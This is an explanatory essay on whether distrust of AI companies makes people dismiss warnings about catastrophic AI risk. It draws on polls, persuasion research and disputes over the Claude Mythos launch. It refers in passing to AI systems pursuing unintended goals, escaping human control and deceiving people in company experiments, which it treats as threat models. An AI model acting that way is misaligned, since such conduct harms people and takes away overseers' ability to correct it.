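# Distrust of AI companies and the dismissal of AI risk arguments

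## AI companies' warnings about AI, and how little the companies are trusted

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists academic signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The Center, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, deliberately kept the statement short. The preamble, which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open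 up discussion.

Some of the company heads have continued to warn about AI since then. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described dangers ranging from large-scale job losses to bioterrorism, and The Irish Times (2026) quoted his view that humanity was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". But most Americans do not trust the AI companies, and some critics, at times including rival company heads, dismiss the warnings as marketing. Distrust of the companies may also make people less likely to believe in the risk, which would be a problem for anyone who thinks the danger is real, including researchers who have never worked for an AI company.

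Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The 2023 statement mentions only extinction and does not describe how it might happen. Researchers usually have two routes in mind. People might use AI to do harm they could not do alone, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Or AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended and become too capable for people to correct or switch off. Survey questions far more often cover lost jobs, misinformation and surveillance, which are also harms of AI but are not catastrophic in this sense. People can worry a great deal about these harms without thinking about extinction.

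### Trust, belief, priority and policy support

Polls on AI cover at least four attitudes, which are easy to mistake for one because the polls tend to report trust, concern and support for regulation side by side. Trust in the companies is the expectation that they will act responsibly and tell the truth. Belief in the risk is how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Priority is how much attention the person thinks the risk deserves compared with other problems. Policy support is whether the person wants rules, such as mandatory safety tests or a slowdown.

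People can believe that AI might cause human extinction and still disagree about how much priority the risk deserves or which policies to support. One person might put the chance of extinction at 5% and rank it above every other problem, while another puts it at 20% but gives it little priority because they think nothing can be done. The people who signed the 2023 statement affirmed that the risk is real and should be a priority, but they endorsed no particular policy.

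YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online for Anthropic (2026) between November 1 and December 11, 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following June. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it. When choosing the three actions most likely to keep AI in humanity's interest, 44% included "prioritizing safety over growth". Out of 20 possible harms, a majority worried about only three (job loss, dependence on AI for thinking, and misinformation), so fewer than half worried about AI "going rogue". Respondents most wanted government action on privacy and child safety, which suggests that many people want rules for reasons unrelated to extinction.

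Distrust may even increase the demand for regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four Americans said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half said slowing AI development would be good. People who think a company is careless have a reason to want someone else to supervise it, so strong support for regulation is poor evidence that the public has accepted the companies' warnings.

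Spillover occurs when distrust of AI companies changes what people believe about the risk, how much priority they give it or what policies they support. It is easy to confuse with discounting, which is milder. A listener who hears Altman warn of extinction may give the warning no weight because he runs a company that sells AI, but this by itself does not change the listener's opinion of the risk.

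Distrust of an AI company can also spill over to the argument itself or to other speakers. A listener may decide that the extinction warning is a sales pitch and end up thinking extinction less likely than before. Or the listener may later hear a university professor with no stake in any AI company make the same case, and assume the professor is an ally of the industry. Spillover to other speakers would be especially damaging for independent researchers, because finding a more trusted messenger would no longer solve the problem.

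### How much people trust the companies and the scientists

Small changes in wording can change survey answers a lot. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of American opinion on AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when offered one, but that all five surveys recorded more negative views than positive ones. Trust surveys need to be read with the same care, because pollsters ask about different groups and about trusting them to do different things.

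In the survey Anthropic published, only 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions, the lowest share for any institution. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a result so unflattering to its own industry. But people can believe what a company says without trusting it to make decisions. A patient who doesn't want a drug manufacturer to write the rules on drug safety might still take its list of side effects seriously.

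Gallup, working with Bentley University, found in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. "Businesses" includes every bank, shop and hospital chain that uses AI, so these figures are only a rough guide to opinion of OpenAI or Anthropic. Pew Research Center asked a more relevant question in a study published in April 2025, which found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

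Americans also trust AI scientists less than scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national panels of US adults to rate scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 items. In February 2025, 1,716 people gave AI scientists an average of 2.97 for trustworthiness and scientists in general 3.56. In November 2023, 1,538 people had given climate scientists 3.62. The gap in competence ratings was much narrower, with AI scientists at 3.65 and climate scientists at 3.83. People largely accept that AI scientists know their subject, but doubt their trustworthiness and values and, above all, think that AI science has unintended consequences. These doubts have little to do with party politics. Liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points in their overall view of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 1.32 points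 for climate scientists.

Distrust of the companies may have spread to the researchers, but other explanations fit these ratings equally well. Walter and colleagues treated AI scientists as one group, whoever employs them, so some respondents may have pictured an engineer at OpenAI and others a professor. People may also rate the scientists lower simply because they fear what the scientists are making.

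When pollsters do specify an employer, people trust researchers outside the AI companies much more than the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and asked whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. In response, 69% gave answers that included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, or international bodies. Significantly fewer chose AI companies and their leaders. Of all these poll questions, this one comes closest to measuring whom people would believe about the dangers of AI.

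The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, campaigns for strong regulation of advanced AI and used the results to criticize companies for hampering "meaningful guardrails". Respondents also read descriptions of advanced AI that named the companies building it and mentioned both great benefits and extreme risks, which could have reduced trust in the companies somewhat. Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest, but independent experts also ranked far above the companies in its survey. People seem to distinguish between the two groups, which counts against the idea that distrust of the companies has spread fully to everyone who works on AI.

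*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette, found that one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, the share was 30%. People who trusted nobody were therefore more likely than average to be very concerned, the opposite of what one would expect if distrust simply made people worry less. But this is only a correlation. Distrust may still reduce some people's worry, and worry about AI may also make people distrustful, which may be the larger effect.

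### Do warnings damage the companies' own standing?

The companies' warnings may also be part of the reason people distrust them. The investor Gavin Baker made a similar charge on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026. He blamed Amodei for feeding the public's negative view of AI, which had helped stir up opposition to data centers, and urged him to present a more positive image, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Altman had complained in April that "doomerism" had not helped, according to *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (Axios, 2026).

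Amodei answered Baker on X on August 15. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he agreed that the public views AI negatively but doubted that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote. He said that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that the causes "go back decades". He therefore expected a cheerful advertising campaign to fail, because most people already regard the promise that AI will cure cancer as deceptive, and wrote that "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quoted another claim from the post, that a company loses no more public trust by being candid about the risks than by staying silent, and might even gain some.

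Ten days later, *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) took the other side, arguing that Amodei has repeated a mistake Pan Am made in the 1980s. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, airlines kept mountains, night flying, open water and even maintenance work out of their advertisements, since any of these might make a customer think of a crash. But Pan Am advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats in the 1980s. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the industry then stopped using the word "safe" for good. Gioino thinks engineers, corporate buyers and investors may take talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence, but a general audience shown Anthropic's television advertisement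 with a burning house and rows of tombstones remembers only that AI is dangerous.

The argument is plausible as a point about marketing, but it rests on analogy, and Gioino doesn't measure trust before and after a warning. The Pan Am episode also fits poorly, because Pan Am was reassuring its passengers, and disaster then made the reassurance look hollow. If anything, this supports Amodei's view that people punish companies for promises they cannot keep. Airlines also still talk about danger, since the law requires a safety briefing on board.

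Amodei has an interest in being found blameless, and he offered no data either. Some figures support him. In Anthropic's survey, federal, state and local governments were trusted almost as little as AI companies, as one would expect if the distrust is older and broader than AI. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI improved for two years after 2023, even though the most famous warning was published in May of that year. Americans' opinion of AI also improved in the fall of 2026, during a period that included a new round of warnings. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put it at 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable in September, and at 46% and 45% in early October. Neither trend measures trust in AI companies specifically, so they can only make Baker's charge less likely.

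A poll of young adults for CNBC points the other way. In August 2026, Generation Lab asked 18- to 34-year-olds whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that 31% trusted Altman and 29% trusted Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei, who is better known for his warnings than either of them, did worse. More than three in four did not trust him, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). His warnings may be the reason, but he is probably also less familiar to young people than Zuckerberg, and respondents who had barely heard of him may have answered no by default.

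People may also be reacting to the individual company heads. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, blames Altman's loss of public trust on a lack of candor. In *Dario takes it on the chin*, Marcus writes that Amodei's trouble is "tone deafness and self-certainty", together with arguments that often look self-serving. On this view, a company head could warn of catastrophe and keep the public's trust if the rest of his conduct earned it.

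In Gioino's argument, the airline's customers stay away because the mention of danger makes them picture a crash. If AI companies lose trust in the same way, it is because their audience takes the danger seriously and holds them responsible for it. Spillover would instead require people to distrust the companies first and therefore think the danger less real. A poll that measures only trust could not distinguish these cases. A pollster would also have to ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, and see whether the answer rises or falls after a company's warning.

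## How people judge a message by its source

Since the 1940s psychologists have measured people's opinions before and after a message, often varying only the name attached to it. Source credibility is their term for how believable a messenger is, and they usually divide it into two parts. Perceived expertise is the listener's belief that the messenger knows the subject, and perceived trustworthiness is the belief that the messenger will report it honestly. A messenger can score high on one and low on the other. A used-car dealer probably knows more about the car than the buyer does, which is why the buyer worries about being misled. Walter and colleagues found a similar split in Americans' ratings of AI scientists.

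### Identical articles under different names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports one of the earliest and best-known of these experiments, run on students in a history course at Yale. The students first filled in what looked like a national opinion survey. It mixed the important questions with unrelated ones, and also asked how much the students trusted a long list of authors and publications. Five days later a guest lecturer, actually the senior experimenter, asked the class to read four short articles on current controversies. One discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine, and another whether television would reduce the number of movie theaters.

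Hovland and Weiss varied the name of the author or publication at the end of each article. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% trusted.

The students learned the facts almost equally well from both kinds of source, averaging 3.36 correct answers on a four-question quiz about each article for the trusted sources and 3.26 for the distrusted ones. But the trusted sources shifted their opinions more. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved toward an article's conclusion and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net shift was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. They described the reaction to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe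 it."

The students' existing opinions also mattered. For the same articles, they thought the facts justified the conclusion in 72% of cases when they already agreed with the article and trusted its source, but in only 37% when they had not agreed beforehand and distrusted the source.

Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so each article had between 25 and 36 readers for each type of source. The results also varied a lot by topic. The submarine article produced a net shift in opinion of 36% when attributed to Oppenheimer and none when attributed to Pravda, but the movie theater article produced a slightly larger shift when attributed to a gossip columnist (16.7%) than to Fortune magazine (12.9%).

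Even distrusted sources rarely moved readers toward the opposite view. The largest such shift was a net 3.8% against the article's position, on a steel shortage, which is one student out of 26. Hovland and Weiss therefore found that readers discounted distrusted sources, with little sign that the distrust turned them against the argument itself. But every reader saw a named source, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell how much of the gap between trusted and distrusted sources came from distrust of Pravda and how much from admiration for Oppenheimer.

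### The sleeper effect

Four weeks later, the students answered the same questions again in an unannounced follow-up. By then the trusted sources had lost their advantage, as the net shift toward them had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3%, while the shift toward the distrusted sources had risen from 6.6% to 14.0%.

Psychologists call a delayed increase in a message's persuasiveness the sleeper effect. A listener at first rejects the message because of who delivers it, then gradually stops connecting the two and starts to find the argument more persuasive. Hovland and two colleagues first noticed something like it during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film changed soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after.

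Hovland's first explanation was that people forget the source, but many of the Yale students remembered it. Among those who had not agreed with a distrusted source beforehand, 93% could name it right after reading and 55% could four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people need not forget the source, only stop thinking of it when they consider the topic.

Other psychologists struggled to reproduce the effect, and in 1973 two reviewers advised the field to give up on it. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues then ran more than a dozen experiments, reported in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (1988), and found the effect mostly when readers learned the reason for distrust after the message, as the Yale students had. They suggested that the message and the reason for doubting it act like two opposing messages, and that the one people receive last fades faster.

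Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies. They distinguish an absolute sleeper effect, in which people who distrusted the source come to agree with the message more than they did at first, from a relative one, in which their agreement may not rise at all but falls less than that of people who trusted the source. They exclude "boomerang" cases, in which the message initially leaves people agreeing with it less than people who never received it, because a later recovery only brings them back to where they started. In the case of AI companies, a boomerang is spillover of distrust from the company to the argument itself.

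Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong first impression. Both were needed because the distrust had to hold back arguments that would otherwise have persuaded people. The increase was larger among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message, and among those who learned about the source after the message. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) offers the same mechanism as a reason why false news can regain influence after a warning, since readers may remember the story but forget that the warning applied to it.

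A warning from an AI company usually fails the last of these conditions. Readers tend to see Altman's or Amodei's name in the headline, before they reach the argument, and each new interview reminds them of it. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people link a communicator and a position so closely that they think of both at once. The effect is more likely in someone who heard the argument from a friend and learned only later that it came from an AI company. AI companies therefore probably can't rely on their warnings becoming more persuasive over time.

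### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners also ask why a particular speaker would say a particular thing. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this in 1978 with a story about a small town whose main company could clean up its waste quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river for good. Wood (1978) describes the design in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Every participant received a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the side of the environment. In some versions he had previously worked with industry and in others with environmentalists. He spoke either to the company's workers or to a crowd of environmentalists and local businesspeople who depended on tourism.

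Participants could expect a knowledge bias because of the lawyer's past, meaning that his view of the facts was distorted. They could expect a reporting bias because of his audience, meaning that he was unwilling to say what he knew. When a lawyer with an environmentalist past gave the environmentalist speech, participants thought he was sincere but didn't put much faith in his conclusion. When a lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere. Both lawyers were less persuasive than one whose past or audience had led participants to expect the opposite speech. If a speaker's background and audience don't explain what he said, listeners are more inclined to think he said it because it is true.

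Wood's follow-up gave less clear results. She had 288 students read an interview in which a man named Jim H. argued against their opinion on restricting pornography on campus. Most of them had first read his views on free speech. They rated Jim less biased and more objective when his position on pornography did not follow from those views. But the effect on their opinions was only marginally significant, and Wood's results and discussion contradict each other about its direction. People may see a speaker as independent without being persuaded.

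An older experiment shows the effect with a criminal as the speaker. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented students with his opinions about law enforcement. He persuaded few of them when he argued for weaker enforcement, which would have benefited him. He was far more persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement, which would have hurt him, even though his record was just as bad. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* recounts this second version.

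Most people would expect a company that sells AI to call it safe. These experiments suggest that if the head of the company instead says AI could kill everyone, listeners should find this more persuasive than a reassurance from the same person. They might even find it more persuasive than the same warning from a lifelong critic of technology, whose opinion they could have guessed.

The prediction holds only if the listener thinks the warning goes against the speaker's interests. A criminal clearly loses from stronger law enforcement. What Altman or Amodei loses by calling AI dangerous is much less obvious, and some critics think they gain, since a product that could end the world must also be very powerful. A listener who agrees with those critics will hear the warning as ordinary promotion and have no reason to give the speaker extra credit. The same warning could therefore persuade one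 person and put off another, depending on whether each thinks it is good for business.

A listener who accepts that a warning hurts the company may still suspect a knowledge bias. People who have spent their careers building advanced AI might sincerely overrate its power, just as the lawyer with an environmentalist past might have overrated the danger to the river. Proving that they are sincere would not remove this suspicion. Independent safety researchers face it too, even though they have no product to sell, since a listener may assume they chose the field because they were already worried.

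### When people weigh the arguments and when they rely on the source

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from the 1980s, predicts when the source will matter most. "Elaboration" means thinking through a message's content. People do more of it when they know enough to follow the argument and when the outcome affects them personally. They then respond mainly to the quality of the arguments. People who lack the ability or motivation rely on something easier to judge, such as whether the speaker seems credible. The model also predicts that opinions based on careful thought will last longer.

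Chaiken (1980) found that readers with a personal stake in a topic responded to the number of arguments, while readers without one responded to the communicator. In Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people can also respond to both at once, so they can find an argument sound and still hold back from accepting it because they dislike its source. The sleeper effect seems to depend on this state of mind.

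People may even think less about a message when they trust its source. The students in Wood's follow-up didn't consider pornography on campus an important issue, and they recalled somewhat fewer of Jim's arguments when he took the unexpected position. Wood thought they paid less attention to the details because they had good evidence that he was unbiased. Eagly and Chaiken had found in 1975 that students remembered more from a speaker who surprised them, but their experiment used topics that mattered more to students, such as their chances of finding a job.

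Hamilton, Hunter and Boster argued in 1993 that Petty and Cacioppo had made the model too general, because people use the source as a shortcut only when they are forming an opinion for the first time. Petty and his colleagues replied that the source also matters when people already have an opinion, and cited an experiment in which a credible source had swayed such people.

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) examined the dispute using 54 sets of data in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, and their results were closer to the critics' view. Low ability or motivation increased the source's influence only among people who had no prior opinion and could not form one from the message itself. Even among these people, the influence faded quickly between the first measurement and the second, which came about two weeks later on average. The categories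 are rough because the researchers mostly had to infer from the topic whether participants already had an opinion. For instance, they assumed that people had views on abortion but not on a fictitious product.

Catastrophic AI risk probably resembles the fictitious product for many people, who have never needed an opinion about it, and abortion for a few, who already hold firm views. Most people also cannot check a technical argument that an AI system might pursue goals nobody intended. Distrust of AI companies should weaken arguments about AI risk most among people without a prior opinion. This effect should fade within weeks unless something renews it, but AI companies are in the news often enough to renew it constantly.

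### Stated conflicts of interest

A speaker has a conflict of interest when they have a stake, usually financial, in whether the audience accepts a claim. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared an alleged conflict of interest with other ways of attacking a scientific claim. In one example, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma reports that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants read only the claim. Others also read one sentence of criticism, for instance that Martinez had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years, or had fabricated some of his data.

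Barnes and colleagues made up the claims or chose obscure ones so participants would not already have firm views. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose), with instructions to judge whether it was true and to set aside their attitude toward the researcher. The table gives the average change in support in points on this scale.

| Criticism | 439 students | 199 US adults |
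|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Flaw in the study | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Reputation for sloppy research | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Degree from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |

An alleged conflict of interest did about as much damage as an allegation of fraud, and neither differed significantly from the other or from a flaw in the study. Barnes and colleagues had wrongly expected criticism of the data to do more harm than criticism of the scientist. Doubts about the scientist's competence had no significant effect. People seem to have cared much more about trustworthiness than about expertise, although a reputation for sloppiness is also a vaguer charge than a consulting contract, which may partly explain the difference.

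Students who read one of the claims without any criticism gave it an average rating of 3.03. The students' average drop for a conflict of interest would move that rating to 3.62, just past the scale's midpoint of 3.5. On average, then, readers would discount such a claim until they were roughly undecided about it, but they would not come to believe the opposite. Barnes and colleagues didn't ask what participants would think if a second scientist, with no such contract, made the same claim, so their results can't show whether distrust extends to other speakers.

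Even doctors, who ought to be better than the public at judging a study on its merits, can be influenced by who funded it. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave American internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funding source. The doctors recognized the more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But when a summary named a drug company as the funder, they had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drug, whether the trial was rigorous or weak.

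Later experiments with doctors found less of an effect. A randomized trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), found no evidence that disclosing funding or a conflict of interest greatly changed their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug, and those who were told that industry had funded it rated its results no less reliable or relevant. The psychiatrists were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome. Those who received visits from drug representatives or money from drug companies found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. Professional readers may distrust an industry in general but trust a particular study no less when the industry funded it.

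Good evidence from a distrusted funder should fare better with experts than with the public. The doctors in Kesselheim's study rated industry-funded trials lower but still gave them credit for rigor, so a company could regain some credibility by doing better research. Participants in Barnes's experiments had only a sentence or two of information, and a consulting contract damaged a claim's credibility as much as a real flaw in the study did. If an AI company publishes a careful experiment showing that its models can deceive people, other researchers can examine the methods, while most of the public will know little more than who paid for it.

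The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a drug company that funds a successful trial obviously wants people to believe the result, while an AI company that reports deception by its own model may be damaging its product's reputation. Readers who see the report as damaging should trust the company more, just as Walster's students trusted the criminal more when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Readers who think frightening results attract customers and investors have no reason to trust it more, and will probably discount the experiment much as Kesselheim's doctors discounted a trial paid for by the drug's manufacturer.

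## Why a company's warning about its own product is read as self-promotion

Some critics think that Altman, Amodei and their colleagues benefit from calling their own product dangerous, but these critics disagree about how. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists three motives that critics have suggested and argues against all of them.

One reading is that the warning is hype. When a company says its AI might one day be able to kill everyone, listeners infer that the software must be very capable. Businesses that want capable software then buy it, and investors who expect those sales buy shares in the company.

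Critics also suspect that the warning distracts from harms the company is already causing. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so attention to human extinction leaves less room for plagiarism, biased software or the water that data centers use. The company then escapes rules about those harms.

According to Alexander, the most popular accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public. In this account, the company persuades a government that AI is too dangerous for just anyone to build, and the government responds by requiring licenses or expensive safety tests. A large company can afford these but a startup cannot, so the large company keeps customers it might otherwise have lost.

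These motives are hard to combine, because a company that hopes to distract a government wants fewer rules, while one that hopes to shut out rivals wants more. A company could want lenient rules for today's products and strict ones for future models, but an accuser would then have to show that it lobbied for both.

### From "criti-hype" to "fear-based marketing"

The suspicion is older than the 2023 extinction statement and was first directed at critics of technology. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended the essay in February 2023, describing criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and feeds on its advocates' hype. The critics at fault had accepted companies' boasts about their products but predicted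 harm where the companies promised benefits.

A Vice program on criti-hype then applied the word to fears that AI will fire "all the nukes" or turn everyone into paperclips. It moved the blame from the critic to the seller by saying that people tell you such things when they are selling something.

In May 2023, leaders of AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk. Weeks later, Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and soon after, a Washington Post article called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes both and disputes them. Both publications objected to where attention was going, and that objection holds even if every signatory was sincere.

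By 2026 the heads of AI companies were accusing each other of using warnings as self-promotion. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave the model to organizations including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom so that they could repair their systems and important open-source software before attackers had a similar model. The participants received $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, and Anthropic donated another $4 million to open-source security.

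Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over the launch of Claude Mythos. He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that it was "clearly incredible marketing", and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them, and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) also reports that he suggested some people in technology use safety as an excuse to keep AI in fewer hands, and promised that OpenAI would lean toward broader releases. His comparison is wrong about the money, since Anthropic was giving away $100 million in credits, although free credits are also a good way to win customers. Altman was a competitor advertising his own company's policy, and three years earlier he had himself signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

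### How much of the Mythos announcement was hype?

Researchers can measure a model's hacking ability, but they can't test whether AI will cause human extinction. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, two skills an attacker needs. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program's code, and an exploit uses that mistake to do something unauthorized, such as running the attacker's own code on someone else's computer.

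Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI said the two models could seem about equal, as some skeptics had argued they were, because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 and because both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also judged Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models".

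The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was weaker. Publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had paid for a huge search, and older models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a code library that had already been audited many times, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

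Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that a wide release would have forced software makers to patch vulnerabilities much faster. Anthropic was therefore right about exploits but may have overstated the advance in finding flaws. People who judged the launch earlier had less evidence. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an expert who thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. Rob Wiblin of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, who had helped spread the alarm in an explainer video, put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

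True claims can be marketing too, so none of this refutes Altman, who had called the launch marketing. A locksmith who warns about burglars sells more locks, even when the warning is true. Epoch AI could establish roughly how powerful the model was, but not why Anthropic announced it the way it did. And a model's skill at hacking is only weak evidence that a later model might escape human control, so people who accept Epoch AI's findings can still think the extinction warnings are hype.

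It is also unclear whether frightening people brings in money. Mulgan (2026) argues in *The AI distraction machine* that to raise capital, the industry's leaders must emphasize AI's power to transform the world. But they can do this without mentioning death. A company that promises to cure cancer also claims that its product is powerful, and it has less to explain to its customers. At least one investor, Gavin Baker, clearly dislikes the warnings.

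### Do extinction warnings crowd out other harms?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organization that reports on automated decision-making, accuses AI executives of creating a distraction by directing attention to harms that have not happened yet. He contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research.

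Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. US and European government documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after the speech, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

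The sequence is consistent with a successful distraction, but it would look the same if von der Leyen had worried about extinction and separately wanted lighter rules for European business. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired. The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, with rules on discrimination as well as on the most powerful models, so any distraction was incomplete.

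Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in subject matter.

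In the first experiment, the participants then rated AI's capability to cause catastrophes and present-day harms. In the second, they rated how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

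One result did favor the distraction charge. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing multiple hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance. Whatever they had read, participants remained more concerned about present harms from AI than about a catastrophe.

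These results make it hard to argue that extinction warnings stop the public from caring about bias or misinformation. They also show that headlines with such warnings can raise belief in catastrophic risk a little, at least right after people read them. But Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of the headlines, not the source of the warning, so they did not test whether the effect holds when the warning comes from an AI company.

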